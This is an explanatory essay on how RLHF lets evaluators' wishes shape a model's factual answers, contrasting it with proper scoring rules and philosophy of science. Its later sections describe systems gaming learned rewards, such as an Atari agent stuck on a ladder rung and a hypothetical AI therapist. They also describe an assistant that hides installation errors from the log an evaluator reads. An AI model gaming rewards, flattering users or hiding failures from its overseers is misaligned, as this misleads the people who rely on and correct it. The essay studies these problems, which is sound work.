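# How human feedback carries evaluators' goals into AI systems, and how to reduce it

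## How human judgements become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on the judgements of people called evaluators or raters. They compare two or more answers to the same question and mark the one they think is better. The developers then adjust the system to give more answers like the ones the evaluators chose. OpenAI said it had used RLHF to train ChatGPT when it released the system in 2022, and Anthropic, Meta and NVIDIA have used it for their own models. The method suits qualities that nobody knows how to write down as a rule, such as a helpful tone. On questions of fact, however, an evaluator can choose an answer because it is true or because they would like it to be true, and the recorded choice doesn't show which.

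### Pretraining on human text

Before anyone rates an answer, developers pretrain a language model, a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. They run it over a very large body of text, mostly from the web, and adjust its parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook still under revision in September 2026, gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base model produced George W. Bush's name, followed by text about the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organizations, and eventually the calendar of 2009.

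Human goals are already present at this stage because people write for a purpose. *AI Safety* (2026) points out that web documents mix factual observations with claims, preferences, requests and attempts at persuasion. A trial report, a manufacturer's brochure and a hopeful post on a patients' forum may all discuss the same drug, and next-token prediction trains a model to continue all three. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) think it plausible that a model trained to imitate human writing also learns to imitate human drives. They add that RLHF makes the problem worse because it rewards outputs for their effects on evaluators' preferences. The claim about imitation is a conjecture, while the claim about RLHF is close to a description of the method. In an earlier paper from the same group, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic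 Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a system that explains the world from observations and neither imitates people nor tries to please them.

### Collecting comparisons

Before RLHF, developers train the base model on examples of questions with good answers, in a shorter stage called instruction tuning. According to Lambert, OpenAI used roughly 10,000 examples in this stage for InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern. OpenAI then used about 33,000 prompts to collect comparisons and 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

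Suppose that one of the prompts comes from a patient, who names a medicine and asks: "Will this drug help?" Suppose also that, on the best evidence, about three in ten patients like this one benefit. The system has produced two answers:

- Answer A: "Yes, you can expect it to help."
- Answer B: "Probably not. About three in ten patients in your position benefit."

The evaluators have not run a trial and will never learn what happened to the patient. Some of them want the drug to help. One has a sister with the same illness, another owns shares in the manufacturer, and a third dislikes seeing a sick person get bad news.

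Developers ask for comparisons because people can often tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one, as Lambert explains in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies his textbook. Feedback formats vary. Anthropic's early interface had an eight-point scale with no option for a tie, OpenAI has shown ChatGPT users two answers side by side, and many products offer only a thumbs up or down. In practice, almost everyone who trains on comparisons reduces them to pairs of one chosen and one rejected answer, without the evaluator's reason.

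### Fitting the reward model

A few hundred thousand choices cannot cover every answer that a system might give, so developers use them to fit a reward model, a learned function that predicts how highly evaluators would rate an answer. It is usually a language model with its output layer altered to produce a single number, the score $r$. The link between scores and choices comes from a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The probability that an evaluator prefers answer $i$ to answer $j$ is

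$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}.$$

If the reward model gives answer B a score of 2 and answer A a score of 1, the predicted probability that an evaluator picks B is $e^2 / (e^2 + e^1) \approx 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72)$, or about 0.73. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same probability, because it depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give a probability of one half.

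Fitting the reward model uses the same formula to infer scores from evaluators' choices. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the evaluator's choice. With the scores above, the loss is 0.31 when the evaluator chose B and 1.31 when the evaluator chose A. Training changes the model's parameters to reduce the average loss. If 73 per cent of evaluators choose B, the average is lowest when B's score is about one point above A's. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the reward model as a learned judge, which training adjusts until its predicted win rates match the human ones.

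The score only has to match win rates, and no term in the Bradley-Terry formula stands for the truth of an answer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) shows that the formula follows if each evaluator picks the answer with the higher sum of a common score and a random error. The error term absorbs only what is random, so anything that pushes evaluators' choices in a consistent direction ends up in the score, whether it is a shared wish or shared knowledge. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) similarly treats any systematic bias in a learned reward as a statistical footprint of the people who gave the feedback.

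Outsiders also find it hard to tell whose judgements shaped a model. The reward model pools the choices of many crowdworkers, and Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) complained in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that developers had rarely released their reward models or evaluated them rigorously, even though they scrutinized the finished language models.

### Training the policy

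In the last step the developers train the system itself, which in this context has the name policy: a rule that assigns probabilities to possible answers. The policy generates answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The usual objective for a prompt $x$ is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\right).$$

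The first part is the average score of the policy's answers $y$. The second is a penalty for moving away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the policy before this step. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The developers choose the number $\beta$, which sets how heavily the penalty counts.

In the drug example, suppose the starting policy gives answers A and B with equal probability, the scores are still 1 and 2, and $\beta$ is 1. The best share for B is then 73 per cent. Raising B's share from 50 to 73 per cent adds 0.23 to the average score and brings a penalty of 0.11, for a net gain of 0.12. Raising it to 90 per cent adds 0.40 but brings a penalty of 0.37, for a net gain of only 0.03. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the best share is above 99.9 per cent.

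Developers want the penalty because the score is only a proxy for what they care about, and a policy optimised for it without restraint ends up giving bad answers that score well. But the penalty doesn't distinguish good reasons for a high score from bad ones. If evaluators' wishes had put answer A one point ahead, the same arithmetic would have moved the policy to 73 per cent A.

### Human-goal bias

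A rating can depend on three things:

- the facts, here whether the drug helps patients of this kind;
- the evaluator's beliefs about the facts;
- the evaluator's goals, meaning what he or she wants, including what he or she wants to be the case.

When evaluators can check the facts, for instance by running a piece of code, the facts can influence their ratings directly. In the drug case, the facts influence ratings only through evaluators' beliefs, and evaluators' goals can influence ratings independently of those beliefs. An evaluator who believes the drug works and one who doubts it but hopes it does may both choose answer A, and the reward model receives two identical data points.

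Human-goal bias here means that a system's answers to factual questions depend systematically on what its evaluators want, as opposed to what is true. One could test for it, at least in a thought experiment, by changing only the evaluators' wishes, while keeping the facts and the evidence they have seen fixed, then collecting new ratings and repeating the training. If the system's answers to a question such as "Will this drug help?" move in a consistent direction, they carry human-goal bias.

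In an invented example, evaluators with no stake in the drug choose the accurate answer, B, 80 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 1.39 in the score. If 40 of every 100 evaluators instead want the drug to work, and those 40 choose B only 30 per cent of the time, B's overall win rate falls to 60 per cent and its lead to 0.41, even though the drug and the published evidence are the same. With 70 such evaluators in every 100, B wins 45 per cent of comparisons, and the reward model scores the false answer above the true one.

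Developers do tell evaluators what to reward. OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT, for example, ran to many pages on how to rank answers for being helpful, truthful and harmless. Such instructions presumably help, but Lambert lists whether annotators follow them or their own values as an open question in the field. Because industrial RLHF is closed, outsiders cannot compare the instructions with the data or with the trained model's behaviour.

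Several other defects can produce the same wrong answer, and they call for different remedies.

Random rating error is the mildest problem. Tired or hurried evaluators sometimes click the wrong answer. If the evaluators without a stake clicked at random in a fifth of their comparisons, B's win rate would fall from 80 to 74 per cent and its lead from 1.39 to 1.05. Even if nine clicks in ten were random, B would still win 53 per cent. Error that favours neither side shrinks the lead without reversing it, and more ratings make the remaining lead easier to detect. When evaluators share a wish, more ratings from them measure its effect more precisely but do not remove it.

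Evaluators can also prefer the false answer out of ignorance. If they have all read an outdated review that put the benefit at seven patients in ten, they choose A in good faith, and the system learns a falsehood that nobody wanted. This differs from human-goal bias in how evaluators respond to information. These evaluators would switch to B if they saw the current trials, whereas an evaluator who chose A out of hope would have no such reason to switch. Real cases are less clean, because people who want a drug to work may also read the trials more generously, so the test above holds the evidence fixed and lets beliefs vary. Shapira and colleagues make a related distinction in their study of sycophancy, which is the endorsement of a user's view even when it is false or unsound. They count only agreement with a false belief that the user's message conveys, and exclude what they call competency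 failures, which occur even when the message conveys no view.

Data can also be skewed in ways that don't reflect anyone's wishes. If the trials enrolled only patients under fifty, a system may overstate the benefit for a patient of eighty. Some skews arise in the ratings themselves. Lambert mentions prefix bias, in which the opening of an answer disproportionately influences the evaluator's choice. This bias is systematic and comes from people, but it would remain even if every evaluator stopped caring whether the drug worked.

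Finally, on some questions the system should learn exactly what evaluators want. Lambert asks which of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish is better, and observes that developers turn to preferences when there is no right answer. Many questions combine fact and preference. The answer to "Should I take this drug?" depends on the chance of benefit, which is a matter of fact, and on how much the patient minds the side effects. A single answer can also combine the two. Evaluators may properly decide how gently the system should break the news that seven patients in ten get nothing from the drug, but they have no authority to change that figure.

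The standard reward model compresses honesty, tone, length and taste into one score, together with the evaluator's psychology and the influence of the rating interface. Lambert and colleagues trace this to the origins of RLHF. Its optimization tools come from control theory, where an engineer could state what counted as success, such as using the least energy over a run. RLHF applies those tools to human preferences, which have no such agreed measure and change over time.

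### Human feedback in 2026

RLHF is now one of several training stages. Developers also use rewards from programs that check whether a mathematical answer is right or whether code passes its tests. DeepSeek combined both methods to train R1. Its developers ran a long stage of reinforcement learning on checkable reasoning problems, and later a final stage that mixed such problems with reward models for general preferences. Ratings by AI models have also become more common. A language model can compare two answers in place of a human evaluator, or grade one answer against a rubric, a list of criteria that another model has often written for that prompt.

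Human comparisons remain in use alongside these. According to Lambert, AI-written text has largely replaced human writing in instruction tuning, but the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, even though academic studies find that AI-made comparisons perform about as well. Businesses also pay for human comparisons. Arena, which grew out of a public site where visitors vote between anonymous models, reached annualized revenue of about 100 million dollars in 2026, within about eight months of starting to sell such testing to businesses.

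No program can check the answer to the patient's question during training, so the reward has to come from a human evaluator or an AI model in that role. With an AI model, the shareholder and the worried sister no longer rate the answer, but their wishes may still influence the reward because the developers of the leading models trained those models on human ratings.

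## What makes a scientific prediction independent of goals

Weather services check their forecasts against the actual weather. If a forecaster announces a 70 per cent chance of rain on a hundred days, it should rain on about seventy of them, and the result of this check doesn't depend on whether anyone wanted rain. Researchers at LawZero, where Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues work on AI systems without goals, model their approach on this kind of prediction. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) starts from the laws of physics, which don't favour any outcome. For example, gravity pulls an apple to the ground in the same way whether the person sleeping under the tree is good or bad.

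The contrast with RLHF rests on two premises:

- Someone compares the forecast with an event, and what happens does not depend on what anyone hoped to hear.
- The rule for scoring the comparison gives forecasters their best expected score when they report the probability they actually believe.

If both conditions hold, the forecast with the best expected score depends only on the evidence about the event, and the target doesn't include anyone's preferences. Forecasts that change the events they describe, such as a public prediction of a bank run, don't meet the condition about events, so they need separate treatment.

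### Proper scoring rules

Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if it favours honest reports in this way. The meteorologist Glenn Brier looked for one in 1950 because he wanted a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, John McCarthy, better known as the designer of the programming language Lisp, was the first to state the idea clearly, in 1956. Let $S(P,Q)$ be the average penalty that a forecaster expects for reporting the probabilities $P$ while believing the probabilities $Q$. The rule is proper if

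$$S(Q,Q) \le S(P,Q)$$

for every $P$ and $Q$, and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when $P = Q$. Under a strictly proper rule, every departure from one's real belief has an expected cost.

The logarithmic score is strictly proper. Its penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. For an event with a probability of 0.7, an honest report and an exaggerated one fare as follows:

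| Reported probability | Penalty if the event happens | Penalty if it does not | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.76 |

The forecaster who reports 0.9 does better seven times in ten, but pays so much more on the other three occasions that the average is worse. For any report $q$ the expected penalty is

$$L(q) = -0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q),$$

which is lowest where $0.7/q = 0.3/(1-q)$, and that happens only at $q = 0.7$.

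A forecast of 0.7 can mean what the forecaster believes or how often such events really occur. Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster who believes 0.9 should report 0.9, but if the event happens only 70 per cent of the time, that report will receive a higher average penalty than a report of 0.7 would. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, therefore say that proper scores encourage forecasters to be honest and to make careful assessments.

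Developers can use the same rule to train a predictor by adjusting its parameters to reduce the average penalty over many records of evidence and outcome. Waghmare and Ziegel include a theorem that a scoring rule is proper if and only if the actual conditional probabilities achieve the lowest expected penalty for every possible relation between evidence and outcome. Under an improper rule, a distorted forecast has a lower expected penalty than the correct one for at least one such relation.

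All proper rules give the perfect forecast the best expected score, but they can rank imperfect forecasts differently. Brier's rule takes the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Suppose again that the probability is 0.7, and that one forecaster reports 0.45 and another 0.90. Brier's rule ranks the second forecaster higher, with an expected penalty of 0.25 against 0.27. The logarithmic score ranks the first higher, with an expected penalty of 0.74 against 0.76, because it penalizes misplaced near-certainty more severely. Waghmare and Ziegel note that such disagreements persist even with infinite data, and advise choosing the rule to suit the application. That choice can reflect what somebody cares about, and it affects which errors an imperfect predictor makes, but it doesn't change which forecast is perfect.

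### Adding an evaluator's wish

Now suppose that an evaluator likes to hear 0.9. One simple way to represent this is a second penalty, the evaluator's displeasure at a report of $q$, equal to $-0.9\ln q - 0.1\ln(1-q)$. It is lowest at 0.9 and contains no reference to what happens. If training gives equal weight to the displeasure and the logarithmic score, the total penalty is lowest at 0.8. More generally, when the event has probability $p$ and the displeasure has a share $w$ of the total weight, the best report is

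$$q^* = (1-w)\,p + 0.9\,w.$$

In the drug example, where three patients in ten benefit, equal weights lead to a report of 0.6. If training uses no outcomes, $w$ is 1 and the best report is 0.9 whether the drug helps everyone or nobody.

Goals can enter a classifier even when it is trained only on outcomes. Fornasiere and colleagues compare a classifier trained on the ordinary logarithmic penalty, which they regard as free of goals, with one whose designers count one class double. If the designers double the penalty for underrating an event of probability 0.7, the report that minimizes the expected penalty rises to $1.4/(1.4+0.3)$, or about 0.82. Anyone who knows about the doubling can work back from 0.82 to 0.7. Evaluators' wishes have no stated weight, so users of a system trained on ratings cannot make the same correction.

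Ordinary language-model training already uses proper scores. The pretraining loss is the logarithmic score for predicting the next token, and a reward model's loss is the logarithmic score for predicting which answer an evaluator chose. A reward model can therefore be a well-calibrated forecast of evaluators' choices. Human-goal bias arises when developers treat this forecast as a measure of how good an answer is and train a policy to maximise it. For the patient's question, a proper score protects the answer from the evaluators' wishes only if the scored event is the patient's recovery.

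### The argument from inductive risk

Philosophers of science have argued since the 1940s about whether science is free of goals. The value-free ideal allows scientists' ethical, political and social values to influence which hypotheses they investigate, but not whether they judge a hypothesis well supported. Epistemic values, which serve knowledge and include accuracy and consistency, may influence both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* distinguishes objectivity as the absence of normative commitments from objectivity as faithfulness to facts.

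Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, attacked the ideal without relying on the familiar complaint that scientists are only human. He argued in four steps:

1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
2. No evidence ever verifies a hypothesis completely.
3. To accept one, a scientist must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
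4. How strong is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be, in the ordinary ethical sense of bad.

Rudner compared a drug that might contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles that might be defective. We demand far more confidence before declaring the drug safe than before declaring the buckles sound. He also wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required before accepting that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously considered the question.

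A little decision theory makes the dependence exact. Let $a$ be the cost of accepting a false hypothesis and $b$ the cost of rejecting a true one. Acceptance has the lower expected cost when the probability of the hypothesis exceeds

$$\frac{a}{a+b}.$$

If wrongly declaring a drug safe is as bad as wrongly discarding it, the threshold for declaring it safe is a 0.5 probability that it is safe. If wrongly declaring it safe is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 0.99. Two scientists who agree on every measurement, and on a probability of 0.9, can reach opposite decisions because they disagree about how much worse one mistake is than the other. Carl Hempel later called the possibility of such mistakes inductive risk.

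The argument refutes any claim that scientific verdicts are free of values. But Richard Jeffrey based his reply on the fact that a probability forecast of 0.9 is not a verdict.

### Jeffrey's reply and Rudner's regress

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires value judgements and concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. He considered the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. A physician may want to inject the vaccine into a child and a veterinarian into a pet monkey, but the hypothesis contains no information about either plan. Accepting it by the veterinarian's standard would endanger the child, and the physician's standard is too strict for the monkey. The scientist can avoid the conflict by giving both of them the same probability and letting each weigh the consequences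 of error, so that one prediction serves many goals.

Rudner had anticipated this argument. He wrote that to determine that a hypothesis has probability $p$ is to accept another hypothesis, namely that its probability is $p$. If accepting a hypothesis always requires a value judgement, so does determining its probability. Jeffrey answered that scientists should no more accept hypotheses about probabilities than hypotheses of any other kind. He still counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his own view, which he thought might prove fatal. Other difficulties he acknowledged were that nobody had a satisfactory theory of how evidence confers probability, and that textbooks on electrodynamics state Maxwell's equations without attaching a degree of confirmation.

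Proper scores answer the regress better than Jeffrey did. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that the chance of rain is 0.6 and that it is 0.8. Her expected logarithmic penalty depends only on the average of the two, so her best report is 0.7. She makes this report while certain that the chance is not 0.7, so she has not accepted the hypothesis that it is. Her report already accounts for her uncertainty about the chance, and she never has to ask whether the evidence is strong enough to accept that hypothesis.

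This resolves the regress for an ideal forecaster, but practical versions remain. Somebody must decide when to stop collecting evidence and publish a figure, and that decision should depend on the downsides of waiting. Scientific advisers are also limited in how they can express their results. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts the criticism of Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion, partly because of these limits. For example, if an adviser has to choose between "likely" and "unlikely", the probability alone doesn't settle a borderline case.

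### Where goals enter scientific work

In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) raised a harder problem for Jeffrey's division of labour. Scientists make many uncertain choices before they have any probability to report, and the people who use the result usually don't hear about those choices. Her main case is research on dioxins, a class of toxic pollutants. In 1978 Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study in which they gave rats dioxin for two years and examined their organs for tumours. Regulators relied heavily on this study.

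The case illustrates four places where goals enter scientific work.

**Choice of question.** Someone had to decide to run an expensive experiment on whether dioxins cause cancer. *AI for Science Needs Scientific Alignment* (Thais, Trotta et al., 2026) cites evidence that adopting AI narrows scientific fields toward problems on which AI makes measurable progress. Such choices determine which questions get answered. They can also mislead people, as when a company sponsors research only on the benefits of its product, but they do not make any particular answer false.

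**Data collection.** The Kociba study used about 50 female rats at each dose. Larger groups would have made both false alarms and missed effects less likely, but a study of 200 rats cost roughly three million dollars. Ethics also limits the data, since researchers may not feed people dioxin. Interested parties can also choose which results to publish. Suppose a drug is equally likely to work or not, and a trial comes out favourable with probability 0.8 if it works and 0.2 if it doesn't. One favourable result then raises the probability that the drug works to 0.80. If the manufacturer instead ran three trials, planning to publish one favourable result if it got any and hide the others, the published result raises the probability to only 0.67. The manufacturer's goals affected the evidence, but a forecaster who knows the publication policy can still calculate the correct probability.

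**Categories.** Pathologists classified the rats' liver slides three times: for the original publication, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. They got different tumour counts from the same slides. In 1990, seven experts used a new classification meant to be clearer, but still resorted to majority votes. Most of the borderline cases were in slides from the two higher doses, which the pathologists could recognize by signs of liver poisoning. They could therefore foresee which way a lenient or strict reading would push regulation. After the 1990 evaluation, Maine relaxed its rules.

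The premise that events do not depend on anyone's wishes is harder to maintain when people must sort those events into categories. Suppose 20 slides in 100 show a clear tumour and 10 are borderline. A pathologist who counts borderline growths as harmless records 20 tumours, and one who counts them as cancer records 30. A predictor trained on those records with a proper score will learn a tumour probability of 0.20 from the first pathologist and 0.30 from the second. In both cases the score rewards matching the labels, including any bias in them. A more exact question helps, such as "Would at least four of these seven pathologists call this growth malignant?" That question has a factual answer, although someone's values may have influenced the decision to ask it.

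Dioxin researchers compared dosed rats with undosed ones and treated a difference as real only if it was statistically significant. A stricter threshold for significance produces fewer false alarms but more missed effects. In this field, false alarms impose unnecessary costs on industry, and missed effects harm public health. Douglas concludes that scientists should weigh those consequences when they choose the threshold. This applies Rudner's argument to a choice made within the experiment. Jeffrey's remedy works here too if the researchers report the measurements and probabilities instead of only whether the difference was significant.

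The contrast with RLHF holds even if goals influence all four of these choices. It concerns the answer once the question, categories and evidence are fixed. Douglas agrees with defenders of the value-free ideal that, given a set of background assumptions, value judgements have no role in whether a piece of evidence confirms a hypothesis. She distinguishes the indirect role of values in deciding how much risk of error to tolerate from the direct role they would play if a scientist believed something because she wanted it to be true. She adds that wanting something to be true is a bad argument for it, in science or elsewhere.

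In *The Risk of Using Inductive Risk to Challenge the Value-Free Ideal* (2016), de Melo-Martín and Intemann argue that people who rely on the argument from inductive risk share their opponents' assumption that social and ethical values should never help determine what counts as evidence. They consider this agreement a weakness in the argument, because a real challenge to the value-free ideal would have to reject the assumption. For judging predictions, however, the agreement is useful. The contrast with RLHF depends only on the relation between evidence and prediction, which the best-known argument against value-free science does not challenge.

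### Background assumptions

Douglas's qualification, "given a set of background assumptions", matters a great deal when evidence is thin. Toxicologists disagreed about whether dioxin has a safe dose, below which it causes no cancer. One tradition holds that every poison has a safe dose, but research on radiation suggests that some causes of cancer have none, and that the risk only shrinks as the dose does. Countries that assumed a safe dose permitted about a hundred times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not.

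The rat data could not settle the dispute. If the lowest dose gave cancer to one additional rat in a hundred, a group of 50 would contain half an additional case on average, which nobody could distinguish from chance. A forecaster can avoid choosing between the theories by averaging their predictions, and Fornasiere and colleagues intend their system to do this when two theories fit all past observations equally well. But the forecaster must still decide how much weight to give each theory. Suppose one theory implies no additional risk at the lowest dose and the other implies 1 per cent. Equal weights give an additional risk of 0.5 per cent, while weights of nine to one in favour of the first theory give 0.1 per cent. The rat data barely change the weights, so the answer depends mostly on what the forecaster assumed at the start.

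A scientist might choose the equal weights out of fear of weak regulation, and a consultant to the paper industry might choose the other weights. No proper score can identify either of them until relevant outcomes are known. Jeffrey noticed a version of this problem in Rudolf Carnap's attempt to make degrees of confirmation a matter of logic. Someone still had to choose the function that turns evidence into a degree of confirmation, and Carnap himself called that a practical decision.

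So even when the evidence is fixed, goals can influence the answer through the prior probabilities. But forecasters can publish their priors and show how the result changes under other ones, while evaluators who want a drug to work don't publish how much that wish affects their ratings. As outcomes accumulate, forecasters with different priors will also usually move toward the same answer, provided that none of them ruled out the truth from the start, whereas more ratings from the same evaluators reinforce the influence of their wish.

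### How much of the contrast survives

The claim that scientific predictions are independent of goals is too strong as a description of science. Much published research reports whether a result passed a conventional threshold, on a question that someone had a reason to fund. LawZero's researchers do not defend the broad claim, and their paper *The Case for Scientist AI* explicitly models its predictor on ideal scientific theories rather than on scientists, who bring "politics and biases" to their work. Fornasiere and colleagues go further and call the partiality of human science a condition of responsibility. They want a disinterested machine because they are not yet sure that AI can handle such responsibility.

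Thais and colleagues raise a different objection, that a machine producing only correct predictions would not be doing science, because science is meant to produce understanding and requires people to argue about which errors matter. This is a good reason not to replace scientists with a predictor, but it does not imply that the predictor's answers would depend on what anyone wanted.

Scientific predictions are independent of goals in a limited sense. If the question, categories, evidence and prior probabilities are fixed, changing what people want doesn't change which forecast is best under a proper score, though it can change which answer human raters prefer. This helps in practice only if someone records the outcome regardless of what they hope for, and if enough outcomes arrive to correct a bad prior. Forecasts of tomorrow's rain easily meet both conditions. Predictions about whether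 a drug will help can meet them after a well-run trial with a result defined in advance, but an evaluator comparing two answers on a screen has no such result to consult.

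## How a rating mixes what people want with what they believe

When developers have no outcome to score an answer against, they could try to correct the ratings by estimating what the evaluators wanted and subtracting its effect, which would leave what the evaluators knew. This is hard because even a sincere choice does not separate what a person wants from what they believe. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, whose AI assistant learns her tastes from her choices. When Alice picks vegetables over ice cream, she may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them but believe they will keep her healthy. If she enjoys them, the assistant should cook them more often, but if she eats them only for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

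A terminal goal is something a person wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something the person wants as a means to it. Every instrumental goal depends on the belief that the means leads to the end. In the drug example, an evaluator may choose "Yes, you can expect it to help" because she thinks hopeful patients take their medicine more regularly. She wants patients to recover, and her belief about hope may be false, but the reward model receives only her choice of the reassuring answer. A system trained on such choices may then reassure patients whom the drug cannot help.

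### Treating means as ends

Marklund and colleagues constructed a small example in which rewarding the means leads to the worst possible result. This may seem to do little harm because it encourages a system to go where people want it to go, and engineers do it deliberately to speed up training.

They describe the system's surroundings as a set of states. Each state $s$ has a reward $r(s)$, which expresses how much the person wants it for its own sake. It also has a value $V_*(s)$, the total reward to expect from that state onwards under the best policy, counted relative to that policy's long-run average. Developers train the system on a proxy $\hat r$, their estimate of $r$. The proxy conflates reward and value if

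$$c\,\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$$

for some $\beta$ above 0 and at most 1. The constants $c > 0$ and $k$ only rescale and shift the proxy, which makes no difference to which policy is best. The number $\beta$ is the degree of conflation, the share of value in the mixture.

The example has three states, and at every step the system chooses whether to move on or stay:

- The common state has a reward of 0. An attempt to move on succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$ at each step.
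- The means has a reward of −1. From here, moving on always leads to the end.
- The end has a large reward, $M$, after which the system returns to the common state.

Let $M$ be 20 and $\epsilon$ be 0.01. A system that always moves on spends 100 steps on average in the common state, gets −1 at the means and gets 20 at the end. Its total is 19 every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step, which is the best any policy can do. A system that stays at the means gets −1 per step, the lowest possible average.

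Suppose the developers' proxy is correct except that it gives the means a reward of 1 instead of −1. According to the proxy, staying at the means earns 1 per step, while moving on earns 21 every 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step. Training on the proxy therefore produces a system that stays at the means and loses 1 per step by the true reward. A smaller mistake would have the same effect. If the proxy reward for the means is $x$, staying earns more by the proxy whenever $x$ exceeds $(x+20)/102$. This is true for any $x$ above about 0.198, a hundredth of the reward for the end.

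A little conflation is enough to push the proxy past that point. The value of the means is 18.6 points higher than that of the common state, because from the means the system is one step away from collecting 20. The system still moves on when $\beta$ is 0.06 but stays when $\beta$ is 0.07. Marklund and colleagues proved that this happens for any minimum degree of conflation, however small, if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ is small enough.

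### Why standard reward learning recovers value

Developers can get this result without specifying a bad proxy by hand. In a common form of reward learning, people compare two short clips of a system's behaviour, and developers assume that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Marklund and colleagues suppose instead that people also consider what is likely to happen next. They use a choice model from *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024), in which a clip's score is its bootstrapped return, the reward collected during the clip plus the value of the state in which it ends.

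Take two clips that start in the same state $s_0$ and last one step, one ending in $s_1$ and the other in $s_1'$. The difference between their scores is

$$\left[r(s_0)+V(s_1)\right]-\left[r(s_0)+V(s_1')\right]=V(s_1)-V(s_1').$$

The developers fit $\hat r(s_1)-\hat r(s_1')$ to the same choices. The fit is perfect when $\hat r$ equals $V$ plus a constant, so they obtain the value function and mistake it for the reward function. The theorem requires people to choose according to the logistic formula behind the Bradley-Terry model, the developers to have unlimited data, and every comparison to be between single steps from a shared starting state. The comparisons must also connect all the states, directly or through a chain of comparisons. People's expectations don't have to be correct. If they wrongly expect a state to lead somewhere good, the learned reward includes their mistake.

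In the three-state example with $\epsilon = 0.01$, a reward function learned this way from people with correct expectations produces the −1 policy whenever $M$ exceeds about 1.01. With longer clips, developers would recover a mixture of reward and value instead of pure value. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real settings, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact weighted average. They prove severe misalignment only for the three-state example and leave a more general theorem to future work.

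The result also depends on how people choose. Knox and colleagues (2024) studied people who judge each action by how close it comes to the best available one, a measure called the advantage. If developers mistake the advantage for reward, the best policy stays the same. But when the learned reward only approximated the advantage, systems trained on it performed poorly in several test environments.

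Something similar happened in 2018, when Ibarz and colleagues trained systems to play Atari games on learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but the trained system climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues think the same could happen wherever a system can rarely return to the final goal but can repeat a step toward it any number of times. They imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. A system that had learned to reward the one-minute successes might keep producing them and never cure the patient, because a cured patient leaves and provides no more reward. A responsible company would notice and fix this, but another instrumental goal might then cause trouble.

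### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Alice can see the vegetables, but evaluators of AI systems often have to judge work that they cannot fully see, such as an answer based on web pages that only the system has read. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses what RLHF produces in such cases. In its main example, an assistant installs software, and the evaluator reads a log of the results. The assistant can keep error messages out of the log, so an empty log may mean that an installation failed and the assistant hid the error, or that the assistant never tried to install the software.

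Lang and colleagues assume that the evaluator forms a belief about what happened and rates the expected return under that belief. If $B(s \mid o)$ is the probability she gives to a course of events $s$ after observing $o$, and $G(s)$ is its true return, RLHF learns

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'}B\big(s' \mid o(s)\big)\,G(s'),$$

which is how good $s$ looks to her. In the following invented case, she thinks an empty log means a hidden failure with probability 0.2 and an untouched computer, with a return of 0, with probability 0.8.

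| What happens | What the log contains | True return | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|---|
| The installation works | A success message | 6 | 6 |
| It fails and the assistant shows the error | An error message | −4 | −4 |
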